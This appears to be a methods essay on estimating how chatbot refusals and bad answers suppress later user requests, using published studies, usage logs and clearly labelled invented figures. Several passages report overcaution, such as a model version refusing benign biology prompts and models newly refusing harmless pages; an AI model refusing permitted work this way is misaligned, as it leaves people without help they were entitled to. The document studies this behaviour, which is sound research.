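None of these researchers tested refusals. A wrong answer about a dose makes people doubt the assistant's ability, whereas they learn about a rule from a refusal. Users may therefore draw a firmer conclusion about medicines after a refusal than after a wrong answer, and a weaker one about everything else, but this is a guess.

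### How far the lesson spreads

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about where a model would succeed. For each one, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard AI tests and included mathematics, law and puzzles.

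In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most people did not revise their estimates. The researchers suggest, for example, that someone who sees a model answer college physics questions may expect it to handle elementary mathematics but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. On this evidence, users who get a bad answer about a dose are unlikely to ask for many fewer recipes.

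The full dataset can't show how often people apply a lesson from one question to another, because after the pilot, Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict which pairs of questions would change people's minds and deliberately used more of those pairs. In their final test set, 43% of pairs changed people's beliefs, but two thirds of that set came from the 1% of pairs that the model rated most likely to do so.

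The pilot may also make the spread look narrower than it is. Most random pairs from the 79 tasks have little in common, whereas one person's requests tend to resemble each other. A user with a long-term illness might ask about doses, side effects and test results, so a lesson that spreads only to closely related subjects could still cover most of her questions. Like the mathematics experiment, the survey measured beliefs, and people who become slightly more doubtful may still ask because asking takes little effort.

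In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and told them after each choice whether that choice had succeeded. Humans solved more of the problems labelled blue (78%, against 66% for the AI), and the AI solved far more of those labelled green (66%, against 23% for humans), so the best policy was to use the AI only for green problems.

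Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that people who expect the same problems to be hard for an AI as for humans will not settle on the best policy. After seeing it beat humans on hard problems, they will assume it must also beat them on easy ones. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a plain black box, the figures were 15% and 73%.

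So most people learned to use the AI for one kind of problem and not the other, which is the same selective behaviour as withdrawal. But they had a lot of help from coloured labels on the problems and clear feedback on every choice. Chatbot users have to tell kinds of request apart themselves, and they often don't find out whether an answer was right.

### Logs that show stable habits

The best evidence against widespread withdrawal comes from Hicke and Tomlinson, who followed Copilot users. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of all requests, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Most of the shift came from new users, who from the start behaved differently than earlier users. Individuals changed much less than the totals did, so the totals alone don't show that people gave up on Copilot as a source of facts.

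If failures had steadily driven established users away from whole subjects, those subjects would have made up a shrinking share of people's requests. Hicke and Tomlinson found few consistent changes of that kind, so heavy, continuing withdrawal from broad subjects seems unlikely among Copilot's users in 2024.

The researchers could easily have missed users who stopped making a narrower range of requests, or who stopped earlier. They sorted conversations into nine purposes and thirty subjects. Questions about doses and train times are both factual lookups, so a user who swaps one for the other would look unchanged when conversations are sorted by purpose. Dose questions would probably be a small part of any subject category that contained them, so losing them might barely change its total.

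A bigger problem is that the comparison can miss users who stop asking early. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's history into quarters and compared the first with the last. If a user was active on 40 days, met a refusal on the second day and never asked about a dose again, eight of the ten days in her first quarter would come after she had stopped, so that quarter would look much like her last. The comparison also excluded people who were active on fewer than four days, because their histories could not be divided into quarters. Some of them may have left because of a bad first experience. Hicke and Tomlinson also note that individuals could change in different directions without moving the averages.

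Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of different purposes and subjects in Copilot users' requests fell by roughly 10 to 30% between the first and last quarters. They interpret this as a move from exploring to settled use. That is plausible, but the drop also fits withdrawal, since people may settle on certain uses partly because the assistant refused or botched the others. Testing this would require comparing users who met refusals with users who did not, which the study doesn't do.

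Its measure of whether the assistant completed the task wouldn't help much either. Two people who checked a sample agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.25). In WildChat, many conversations labelled incomplete had no real task, such as those where the user only said "Hi".

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on a larger version of WildChat and found a different pattern. Its less active users tried more kinds of request over time, and its most active users showed no clear change. But WildChat has far too many heavy users to represent the public. Even its least active users devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among Copilot's least active users. The researchers think this is probably because WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. Such users may know how to get around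 a refusal, in which case WildChat would understate how easily refusals discourage other people.

WildChat is also a poor source for tracking users over time. After filtering, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million scrambled internet addresses, or about 1.4 per address.

Zhu and colleagues saw users settle into ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions, but the number of different kinds of request that regular users made kept rising at a steady rate of about two every three sessions. Users' phrasing also became more varied again when they moved to a newer model.

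However, the steady rise doesn't show that users kept making their earlier kinds of request. The count is cumulative, so if a user asked about a dose once and never again, her total still includes that kind of request. Zhu and colleagues also left out people with three sessions or fewer because they needed a history to study.

### Follow refused users and answered users

A direct test would compare users whose requests were refused with users whose nearly identical requests were answered, and count how many in each group later asked about the same subject. No published study appears to have done this for a chatbot. Kireyev's method matches the prompts but measures only whether the conversation continued. Dreyfuss and Raux could not have run this test on Dewey's logs, because the records they had contained nothing about users except their questions. A company whose logs are linked to accounts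 already has the data to run it.

The analyst starts with each user's first dose question, if the logs go back that far, because later questions come disproportionately from people whom earlier refusals did not put off. Next, the analyst matches refused and answered users on the wording of the question, as Kireyev does, and also on account age, frequency of use and usual topics. The follow-up period should be equally long for both groups and begin a day or so after the question, so that a refused user who immediately rephrases it does not count as having come back.

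Here are the results of an invented test with a follow-up of four weeks.

| Invented figures | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still active (sent any request) | 700 | 760 |
| Asked about a dose again | 140 | 228 |
| Share of all users who asked again | 14.0% | 22.8% |
| Share of active users who asked again | 20% | 30% |

Among all users, the refusal lowered the share who asked again by 8.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. If the matching worked, this is a fair estimate of the refusal's effect on the group. It means that 39% of the people who would otherwise have asked about a dose again did not.

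The refusal also affected who remained active, so the 700 and the 760 active users are no longer similar groups, even if the analyst matched them well at the start. Comparing their rates, 20% against 30%, therefore doesn't isolate withdrawal.

Suppose that a refusal never persuades anyone to stay. The 760 active users in the answered group then consist of 700 who would have stayed anyway and 60 whom a refusal would have driven away. Nobody can tell which users are the 60. They may have come mainly for advice about medicines, and all of them may have asked about a dose again. In that case, 168 of the other 700 asked again, or 24%, and the refusal lowered the rate among people who stayed by 4 points, to 20%. If none of the 60 asked again, 228 of the other 700 did, or 32.6%, and the refusal lowered the rate by 12.6 points.

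The apparent 10-point effect among active users could therefore be from 4 to 12.6 points. The refused group has 88 fewer people who asked again. Between 28 and all 88 of them stopped asking about doses but kept using the assistant, and the rest left it. An analyst should report both comparisons, using the one among all users to estimate missing demand and giving the effect among active users as a range.

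The same caution applies to one comparison in the Dewey experiment. Among parents who chose the link, 6.5% of those who had seen understandable errors went on to use the chatbot, compared with 2.3% of those who had seen strange ones. The errors had already influenced who chose the link, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

An answer also changes what people need. Someone who has learned how long to wait between painkillers may have no reason to ask again this month, while someone the assistant refused still wants to know and may try again three days later. If the analyst counts that attempt as a return, the refusal will look less harmful than it was. The analyst should therefore count repeats of the original question separately from new questions about doses.

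To estimate missing demand, the analyst also needs to know how many dose questions each person sent, counting zero for those who sent none. Some people in the answered group will be refused when they ask more questions and will then stop, so the gap in requests between the groups understates the difference between an assistant that always answers well and one that refuses. The share who ask at least once more doesn't have this problem, because any later refusal of a dose question comes after the person has already asked again.

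The analyst can count later requests in other categories to see what else users stop asking about after a refusal. Suppose that after the assistant refuses a question about doses, the share of users who ask about doses falls by 8.8 percentage points, the share who ask about side effects falls by 3 points, and the share who ask for recipes stays the same. The refusal has then discouraged users from asking about medicines but not from using the assistant. If requests of every kind fall in the same proportion, users have probably left. A rise in general questions about how painkillers work would suggest that some users are still trying to meet the same need with milder questions.

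The test can also measure the effect of a capability gap by comparing what users ask for after good and bad answers. The analyst has to judge which answers were bad, and should expect a smaller effect where users could not tell that an answer was bad.

### Compare newcomers with long-standing users

A follow-up includes only people who were still asking when the records began, so it misses those who had already given up. Newcomers' requests give a rough idea of what those people might once have asked, because newcomers have had little time to learn what the assistant refuses.

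Composition change can account for the whole gap between newcomers and longer-standing users. Suppose that in June, newcomers send 80 dose questions per 1,000 requests, while people who joined in January send 50 (all figures here are invented). If the January group also sent 50 per 1,000 in its own first month, then nobody has stopped asking, and experience with the assistant explains none of the gap. The two groups could differ because the June newcomers joined after an advertising campaign aimed at people who care for elderly relatives.

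A change in who joins can also hide withdrawal. If the January group has fallen from 80 to 50 by June, but most of the June newcomers are programmers who also send 50, the two groups will look the same. Copilot's newcomers differed in this way from people who had joined a few months earlier, so comparing the two groups on a single date would have been misleading.

Comparing each group with its own first month is safer, but the people who remain in June are still not a fair sample of those who joined in January. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who went on to use Copilot heavily behaved differently from others even early on. The analyst should therefore take the January figures only from people who were still active in June, which gives the change among those who stayed. Requests lost when others left are also part of missing demand, but they need a separate estimate because people leave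 for many reasons.

Some of the decline will be unrelated to refusals. New users try things out of curiosity, and the narrowing that Hicke and Tomlinson observed may be partly due to that curiosity fading. A category that the assistant has always handled well can show how much decline to expect without refusals. If the January group's recipe requests fell by 10% over the same months, its dose questions would have fallen from 80 to 72 per 1,000 without any refusals. They actually fell to 50, so the shortfall is 22 rather than 30. This correction assumes that curiosity about recipes and about medicines fades at the same rate. The analyst can check this assumption by repeating the comparison with several other well-handled categories.

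Newcomers may also have used another chatbot, or heard that chatbots won't discuss medicines. If they hold back requests from the first day, their first month will understate what they would otherwise ask, and the comparison will miss those requests.

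## Compare requests before and after the model changes

Even people who have held back dose questions since their first day may start asking them once they hear that a new version answers them well. The rise in dose questions after the change then shows part of the demand that was missing from earlier requests.

To use the rise in dose questions, an analyst has to confirm that the assistant's behaviour changed, estimate how many of them people would have sent anyway, follow a fixed group of users, and wait for news of the change to spread.

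### Confirm that the answers changed

A new version of a model may not give users different answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, found that refusal behaviour varied more between model families than between generations of the same family. When refusal rates do change, they can rise or fall. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models that handle both images and text, and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often.

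Anthropic tightened Claude Opus's refusals between two closely spaced releases. *RefusalBench* (2026) ran the same 141 prompts about biological research five times each on three versions of the model. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had usually answered, and it answered none that version 4.6 had usually refused. *RefusalBench* classes 21 of the 23 as benign.

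Companies also change how a model behaves without renaming it, so an analyst should run the same test prompts at regular intervals and keep the answers. Dai, Lurie and colleagues did this from outside the companies in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Every two weeks, their system asked several models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. Because the prompts stayed the same, a jump in refusals between two rounds suggests that the company changed something.

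Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one group of pages about Israel rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages about abortion that it had repeated before, and its reasons included "detailed medical instructions or dosages". OpenAI had announced neither change. The GPT-5 change matters to an analyst who studies questions about doses, because it might have started a drop in those questions that autumn.

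A model can refuse a prompt by chance, and GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20% because it refused just two pages. When GPT-4.1 also began to refuse more pages about abortion, Dai and colleagues reran some of its prompts 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. A single run would miss a refusal like that one time in four. They did the reruns after the rise, so the results can't show how often the model would have refused the same pages in August. Repeating each prompt in every round avoids this problem.

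The choice of test prompt can create an apparent change that few users would notice. OpenAI says that GPT-5 refuses less, and in Dai and colleagues' tests it refused 1.2% of pages, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. Most of that difference came from refusals that cited the length of the text, which made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without those, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. Length may not be the real reason, since GPT-4.1 refused one page as too long but repeated hundreds of longer ones. Still, someone who asks a one-line question about paracetamol may have noticed no difference between the two models. An analyst who wants to know whether an assistant has changed how it answers dose questions should test it with dose questions.

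Changes in how a model words its refusals can also mislead. Dai and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models apologise less when they refuse. Software that searches for the old apologies would count some of the new refusals as answers, so the models would appear to have become more permissive when they hadn't. Dai and colleagues made a separate list of phrases for each model, which helps when comparing two models but not when one model's wording changes later.

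The test also has to use the product that people use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. On the website, the model refused in all 15 runs. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model, it gave a score of 25 every time.

### Why replaying old prompts finds no missing questions

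Potts and Sudhof used fixed prompts to estimate how many of WildChat's failures newer models would avoid. They took 2,000 conversations in which the user sent only one message and gave those messages to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The share of failures fell from 41.7% with the original replies to under 10% with the new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the replies, including its own, so the exact figures may be inaccurate, but a drop this large is probably real.

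A replay measures how much better the new answers are to questions that people asked at the time, so it misses questions they had already stopped asking. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their experiment doesn't account for how users' behaviour has changed since. They had also removed conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the newer models refuse less.

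By the end of the invented twelve-week example, users were sending 2,157 dose questions a week, and the assistant refused 863 of them. If a new version answers every dose question, replaying that week's log will show 863 more answers. But users had stopped sending another 7,843 questions a week. If they resumed sending all of those, the new version would answer 8,706 more questions a week, about ten times the gain the replay shows.

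### Estimate what would have happened anyway

To find out whether people return, the analyst has to count live requests. In a new invented example, users send 12 dose questions a week per 1,000 active users before the assistant starts to answer them well, and 30 some months later. Requests in other categories, which the change did not affect, grow by 10% over the same period. Without the change, dose questions would presumably have grown by 10% as well, to 13.2. The excess is

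excess = after − before × growth in comparison categories = 30 − 12 × 1.10 = 16.8

Economists call this design difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. The usual version subtracts amounts rather than growth rates, which can give a very different result. Suppose the comparison categories together rose from 100 to 110 requests per 1,000 users. Dose questions rose by 18 and the others by 10, so subtracting amounts would leave an excess of only 8. Growth rates make more sense here because a general increase in use will probably add more requests to a large category than to a small one.

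The estimate assumes that dose questions would have grown at the same rate as the comparison categories. An analyst can test this on earlier data by pretending that the change happened three months sooner. If the calculation shows an excess at that date too, the comparison is poor.

Seasonal changes are a common cause of such a failure. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report on how people use Claude that tax questions surged just before the American filing deadline of 15 April and that personal requests peaked at weekends. Dose questions may well rise in flu season while recipe requests do not. Comparing the same weeks in two years helps, as long as the service did not change much in other ways.

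The comparison categories also have to be unaffected by the change, so recipes and translation are safer choices than other questions about medication. People who find that the assistant now discusses doses may also ask more about side effects, and using those questions for comparison would make the excess look too small. General questions about how painkillers work could cause the opposite error. Some users had been sending them as a milder substitute for questions about doses, and if these users now ask about doses directly, the comparison category falls and the excess looks too large.

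A general upgrade may affect every category of request. Anthropic (2025) reported that the shares of coding, education, science and health requests all rose after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a later report, Anthropic noted that usage had shifted while its models improved, its product gained features and its user base broadened. These simultaneous changes make it hard to attribute a rise in one kind of request to any one improvement. A narrow change, such as a new rule about medicines applied to the same model, gives a much clearer test.

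Analysts should also measure requests per user rather than each category's share of all requests, because that share can fall while people use the category more. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Total messages grew more than fivefold over the same year, so the number of writing messages more than tripled.

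### Follow the same people

The 16.8 extra questions may come from people who joined after the change. To find out, the analyst follows everyone who was active in the month before the change and counts those who leave as sending nothing. In this fixed panel, dose questions rise from 12 to only 21.

| Invented figures, dose questions a week per 1,000 users | All active users | Fixed panel |
|---|---|---|
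| Before the change | 12 | 12 |
| Expected after 10% growth | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| After the change | 30 | 21 |
| Excess | 16.8 | 7.8 |

The panel's rate is 7.8 higher than expected, an excess of 59%. A change in who uses the assistant may explain the other 9. For example, news that the assistant now discusses medicines could attract people with long-term illnesses. The analyst can check whether this is plausible by looking at what the newcomers ask. If nobody left the panel and its members now make up 60% of active users, the newcomers must be sending 43.5 dose questions per 1,000, about twice the panel's rate.

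Small panels can give very imprecise results. A panel of 10,000 people would send about 120 dose questions in the week before the change and 210 in the week after. If each question were independent, the excess of 7.8 would have a margin of error of about 3.7. A few people who ask many questions could make the estimate even less certain, so it is better to average over several weeks.

The mix of a chatbot's users can change a lot. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 80% of ChatGPT's active users had typically masculine first names in the months after its release, and 48% did by June 2025. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) suggests that early users of Claude favoured a few valuable tasks, such as coding, and that later users brought a much wider range.

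Existing users can also shift the totals by changing what they ask. Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of ChatGPT use between June 2024 and June 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to such changes. The non-work share of the earliest users' messages closely tracked the share among all users. At Copilot, by contrast, new users caused most of the shift. An analyst needs the panel to find out which pattern a service follows.

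A panel still needs comparison categories, because established users' habits change too. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per active user grew within every group of users who had signed up at around the same time. Some of that growth would appear in dose questions even if the assistant handled them no better than before.

The panel's start date also affects the estimate, because a panel of last month's users leaves out everyone who had already stopped using the assistant. Starting with everyone who was active a year before the change includes many of them. Many of these people left for other reasons, but their absence should reduce the number of dose questions and the number of requests in the comparison categories by similar proportions.

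### Three new models on OpenRouter

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used a simpler before-and-after comparison to study whether new models attract new use or take it from older ones. His data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps and developers send requests to hundreds of models. The data cover daily use from 11 January to 11 April 2025, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

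| Model and release date in 2025 | What happened to comparable models | Fradkin's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 February | None fell as its use rose | It greatly expanded the market |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, and the others showed no clear change | It drew mainly on the older Claude model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | No clear change | It expanded the market |

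If a new model adds use without taking it from other models, some of that use may have been missing before. This reading depends on two assumptions that Fradkin states. The first is that nothing else of similar importance happened at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. The second is that the release itself did not make people start or stop using OpenRouter. The second is harder to accept for the Gemini models, because some developers may have been buying a model directly from its maker and come to OpenRouter to try Gemini. Their use would look like new demand, although they had only changed where they bought access.

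OpenRouter's traffic also rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day in those three months. When traffic grows this fast, a model can lose customers to a newcomer without its own traffic falling, because new customers replace those who left. A better test would be whether rival models grew more slowly than expected after the release.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was cheap, so its price might explain the extra use. *State of AI* (2026), a later study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that a model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. That comparison may understate the effect of price, because the models also differed in quality and better ones often cost more. Fradkin points out that a researcher would need to see the same model's price change to isolate the effect of price. Price may have mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because OpenRouter first offered it free, with limits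 on developers' use.

Tokens are a poor measure of requests because Gemini 2.5 Pro works through a problem before it answers, which uses more tokens for the same question. The data also record which model people used but not what they asked, so they can't separate needs that older models had failed to meet from needs that arose with the new one. Because OpenRouter's traffic comes disproportionately from programming and role-play apps, the results may not apply to people who ask a chatbot about painkillers.

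### The image boom of 2025

In late March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that over 130 million people made more than 700 million images in the first week, according to Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*. Chatterji and colleagues counted images and other media as one category, which grew from 2% to just over 7% of messages in about a year. Its share had a large spike in April 2025, then fell but stayed well above its old level. Since the total number of messages grew more than fivefold, the number in this category probably grew more than tenfold.

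Much of the early rise came from new users. Morris (2025), in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*, reported a million sign-ups in a single hour. Orosz (2025), in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images*, reported 100 million new users in the first week. If that is right, as few as 30 million of the 130 million people who tried the feature may have been existing users. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the user base doubled in a few weeks. Chatterji and colleagues count nearly 350 million weekly users in November 2024 and more than 700 million in July 2025, so for the user base to have doubled that quickly, nearly all the growth of those eight months would have to have happened in those few weeks. Altman may have been using a different measure.

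Some of the requests were probably missing before because the old version couldn't meet them. BGR's *Why Did ChatGPT Go Down This Week?* notes that the new generator could put correct text in images, "a first for ChatGPT". Someone who wanted a birthday invitation with readable words might have tried in January and given up after seeing garbled letters. If she asked again in April, her request counts as demand that had been missing.

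Other requests were almost certainly induced. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* links the surge to a craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Few people probably needed a cartoon of their family in that style before they saw their friends' versions.

The categories that Chatterji and colleagues used don't separate these two kinds of request, and neither does how long an increase lasts. The lasting rise may include induced demand, since people may keep making cartoons for fun long after the craze. Missing demand may also account for part of the spike, if some requests came from people who had wanted a logo for months and needed only one.

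An analyst with access to the logs could do better by finding people who had tried and failed to get text into an image before March, then counting how many tried again. That count would be a minimum estimate of missing demand, since it leaves out everyone who never tried. It would also be too low if people ran into limits on use. BGR describes outages in the busy first days, and The Decoder notes that free users had limited access.

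Induced demand should affect dose questions less, because a better chatbot doesn't make people need medicine more often. But some people who hear that the assistant now discusses medicines will ask about a dose just to see whether it's true.

### Novelty and slow news

People who try out the new version inflate the estimate, while people who never hear about it lower it. Fradkin found that the use of new models settled within a few weeks, but his data mostly reflect developers, who have good reasons to follow releases. Someone who stopped asking about doses a year ago has little reason to check again. Zhu and colleagues found that users' habits form early and stick, which also suggests that people would return slowly. Established users send more messages over time, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute to better models and to people slowly discovering what the existing models could already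 do.

The weekly figures help tell the two errors apart. If the excess in the panel is 12 in the second week, 9 in the sixth and 7.8 in the twelfth and thirteenth, curiosity has probably worn off. If it climbs from 2 to 5 to 7.8 and is still rising, people are still finding out about the change, and it's too early to stop counting. A flat line is harder to interpret, because the two effects can cancel each other out.

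A company can measure the effect of the news by telling a random half of the panel that the assistant now answers questions about doses. Suppose that after three months the informed half sends 27 dose questions per 1,000 people and the other half sends 21 (these figures are also invented). With the same 10% growth, the excess is 13.8 per 1,000 in the informed half and 7.8 in the other, so a before-and-after comparison without the notice would have captured little more than half of the demand. The higher figure may overstate demand, since a notice can prompt questions that people would not otherwise have asked, or understate it, since many people ignore notices.

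When a developer opens a restricted feature only to approved users, researchers can also compare their requests with those of applicants who are still waiting, provided that the order of approval doesn't depend on how much applicants need the feature. Comparing approved users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who apply already want the feature.

Repeated attempts after a refusal also distort the comparison. A user who rephrases a refused question three times adds four dose questions to the log. If the new version answers the first attempt, the same user adds only one, so the count falls even though the user hasn't stopped asking. The analyst should count repeated attempts at the same question as one request, both before and after the change.

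Analysts can also make this comparison when an assistant starts to refuse more. For example, after Claude Opus 4.7 began to refuse harmless biology prompts, Anthropic could have checked whether the same researchers sent fewer biology requests in the following months than their other requests would predict. *RefusalBench* tested only the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether researchers changed what they asked. This version of the test has some advantages, since nobody makes fewer requests out of curiosity and users learn of the change when the assistant refuses them. The fall measures the requests that users stop bringing. If the developer later reverses the change, analysts can use the number of requests that don't come back to judge how long users remember a refusal.

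## Compare the logs with competitors' and search data

If an assistant has always refused dose questions, the analyst has no change in its behaviour to study. Another service that answers them may have a record of how often people ask. If dose questions are common on a rival chatbot or a search engine but rare in the assistant's logs, users may have taken them elsewhere (displacement). This comparison can also pick up people who were put off by a rumour and never asked the assistant about a dose.

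### Work out how many requests to expect

The analyst first has to sort both services' requests into the same categories. Published figures seldom allow this, because each study defines its own categories. Yan and colleagues sorted the ShareChat conversations using a health category that also covers fitness and beauty, and one of its sample questions is "How to do my eyebrows." A question about a dose might go there or under specific facts. It is safest to run one classifier over both logs.

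Even then, a few false alarms can hide much of the difference in a rare category. Suppose that dose questions are 1.5% of requests on one service and 3% on another, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everything else (these figures are invented). The measured shares will be 2.3% and 3.7%, so a twofold difference looks about 1.6-fold. The correction for sensitivity and false alarms described earlier applies too.

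Both services' requests also need to be counted the same way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that ChatGPT conversations in its ShareChat sample averaged 7.5 exchanges, while those in WildChat averaged 3.3. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, averaged 1.6. If conversations on one service have more exchanges, the same number of dose questions makes up a smaller share of its messages. Counting each distinct request once avoids this problem.

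The next step is to match the mix of users. In the running example, which is invented throughout, dose questions are 1.5% of the assistant's 1,000,000 requests and 6% of another service's. But people over 60 send half of the requests on the other service and only a fifth of those here. On the other service, 11% of their requests are about doses, compared with 1% for everyone else. Reweighted to resemble this assistant's users, the other service's share is

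0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1% = 3%

The expected number of dose questions is not simply 3% of 1,000,000, because any extra questions would add to the total. If the other 985,000 requests stay the same, then

expected = 985,000 × 0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 30,460

The assistant received 15,000 questions, so about 15,460 are missing, or 103% of the number it received. Without the reweighting, the same calculation would give about 47,900 missing questions, roughly three times as many.

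Reweighting can also remove part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure. If many older people left the assistant because it refused their dose questions, older people send a smaller share of its requests than they otherwise would. If they still sent 30%, the reweighted share would be 4%. Weighting by the mix of people who signed up, rather than those who remain, reduces this problem.

A second problem is that the other service may have received the questions that are missing here. If both services receive 985,000 other requests and have similar users, each would normally get about 22,730 dose questions. If 7,730 of those questions move from this assistant to its rival, this assistant gets 15,000 and the rival gets 30,460. The comparison again shows 15,460 missing, twice the true number, because each displaced question lowers one count and raises the other. The error is small if the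 rival is much larger or if the questions went to many different places.

### Why assistants' topics differ

A gap between two services is weak evidence of refusal on its own, because people use different assistants for different things. Yan and colleagues found that requests for information made up 63.3% of the total on Perplexity, 42.8% on Grok, 38.3% on Gemini and 34.2% on ChatGPT. Claude had the largest share of requests for technical help, at 17.0%. They attribute these differences to people bringing each assistant the requests that seem to suit it.

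Applying the formula to ChatGPT and Perplexity gives an absurd result. Of every 1,000 ChatGPT requests in ShareChat, 342 were for information and 658 were for other things. To match Perplexity's share, ChatGPT would need 1,135 requests for information, so 793 would seem to be missing. A much more likely explanation for the difference is that people who want to search the web choose a chatbot designed for it.

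Yan and colleagues found the shared chats by searching the Internet Archive, which also affects these proportions because ShareChat leaves out any chats the archive had not recorded. People probably share few conversations in which the assistant refused. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with about 6% in WildChat. Comparisons between services would still work if sharing removed the same proportion of every kind of request on every service, but nobody has shown that it does.

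The services' conversations also cover different periods. ChatGPT's run from May 2023 to August 2025, while Grok's begin in December 2024. Only 946 of the 142,808 conversations come from Claude. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users are unusually heavy ones, so WildChat can't show which differences are real.

An analyst with better data can test several other explanations for a gap in dose questions.

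| Possible reason | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | People who pay nothing on either service | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Privacy | Other private subjects that this assistant handles well, such as debt | They are about as scarce here as dose questions |
| Speed | Other quick questions, such as cooking times | They are also scarce here |
| Habit | Health subjects that this assistant handles well, such as exercise | They are also scarce here |

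A more direct test compares questions within the category. Suppose the assistant refuses 70% of questions about opioid doses and 5% of those about vitamins (these figures are also invented). If opioid questions are a third as common on the assistant as on the other service, and vitamin questions are equally common on both, price and speed are poor explanations for the gap because they should have reduced both kinds of question. Privacy could still explain it, since people may be more guarded about opioids.

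### Role-play on OpenRouter

Role-play, in which the model plays a character in a game or story, is one real example. On OpenRouter, the marketplace where Fradkin studied new models, users can choose between closed models, such as Claude, and open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. *State of AI*, a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, found that role-play made up about 52% of open-weight model use. It suggests this is partly because these models are often less constrained by content filters. If so, closed models may be missing role-play requests because they refuse them.

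Three of the paper's five authors work for OpenRouter, and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They had data that outsiders lack, but they also have a commercial interest in the market they describe.

They used records of when each request was made, which model handled it, and how many tokens it used, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, but did not see any text. To identify what people were asking for, OpenRouter ran Google's text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses. The sample included only users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and some people with private or explicit requests may have declined. The category figures begin in May 2025.

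The classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, although the average prompt had grown to over 6,000 tokens. Apps often put their own instructions first, so a label may describe the app rather than the user's latest request. Token counts also overstate the number of role-play requests if an app resends the whole story with every new message.

By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens and 58% of role-play tokens. Combined with the 52%, these figures imply that role-play made up roughly a fifth of closed-model use. The estimate is approximate because the figures are rounded and cover different weeks.

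Refusals of adult content could account for some of the difference between a fifth and 52%. About 15% of role-play tokens carried an adult label, while nearly 60% were labelled as role-playing games. Even if all the adult role-play took place on open-weight models, and only because closed models refused it, role-play would still make up about 44% of open-weight use without it. Refusals could have a larger effect than this suggests, because models also refuse some violent scenes, and a story may become explicit after the first 1,000 characters. Still, closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025, so they were not refusing most of it.

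Their share had fallen to 42% by late 2025. A constant level of refusal can't explain that fall by itself. Closed models might have become stricter, or new open-weight models might have attracted users tired of refusals, but the study did not measure refusals.

Price is another possible reason. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, cost about $0.39 per million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94, a difference that matters to someone who spends hours on a long story. But if price were the main reason, cheap closed models should also attract a lot of role-play. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, cost only $0.15. *State of AI* breaks down use for Google's models only as a group, and it highlights translation, science, technology, law and general knowledge rather than role-play. This is mild evidence that price isn't the whole explanation. A proper test would compare role-play on individual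 open and closed models that cost about the same.

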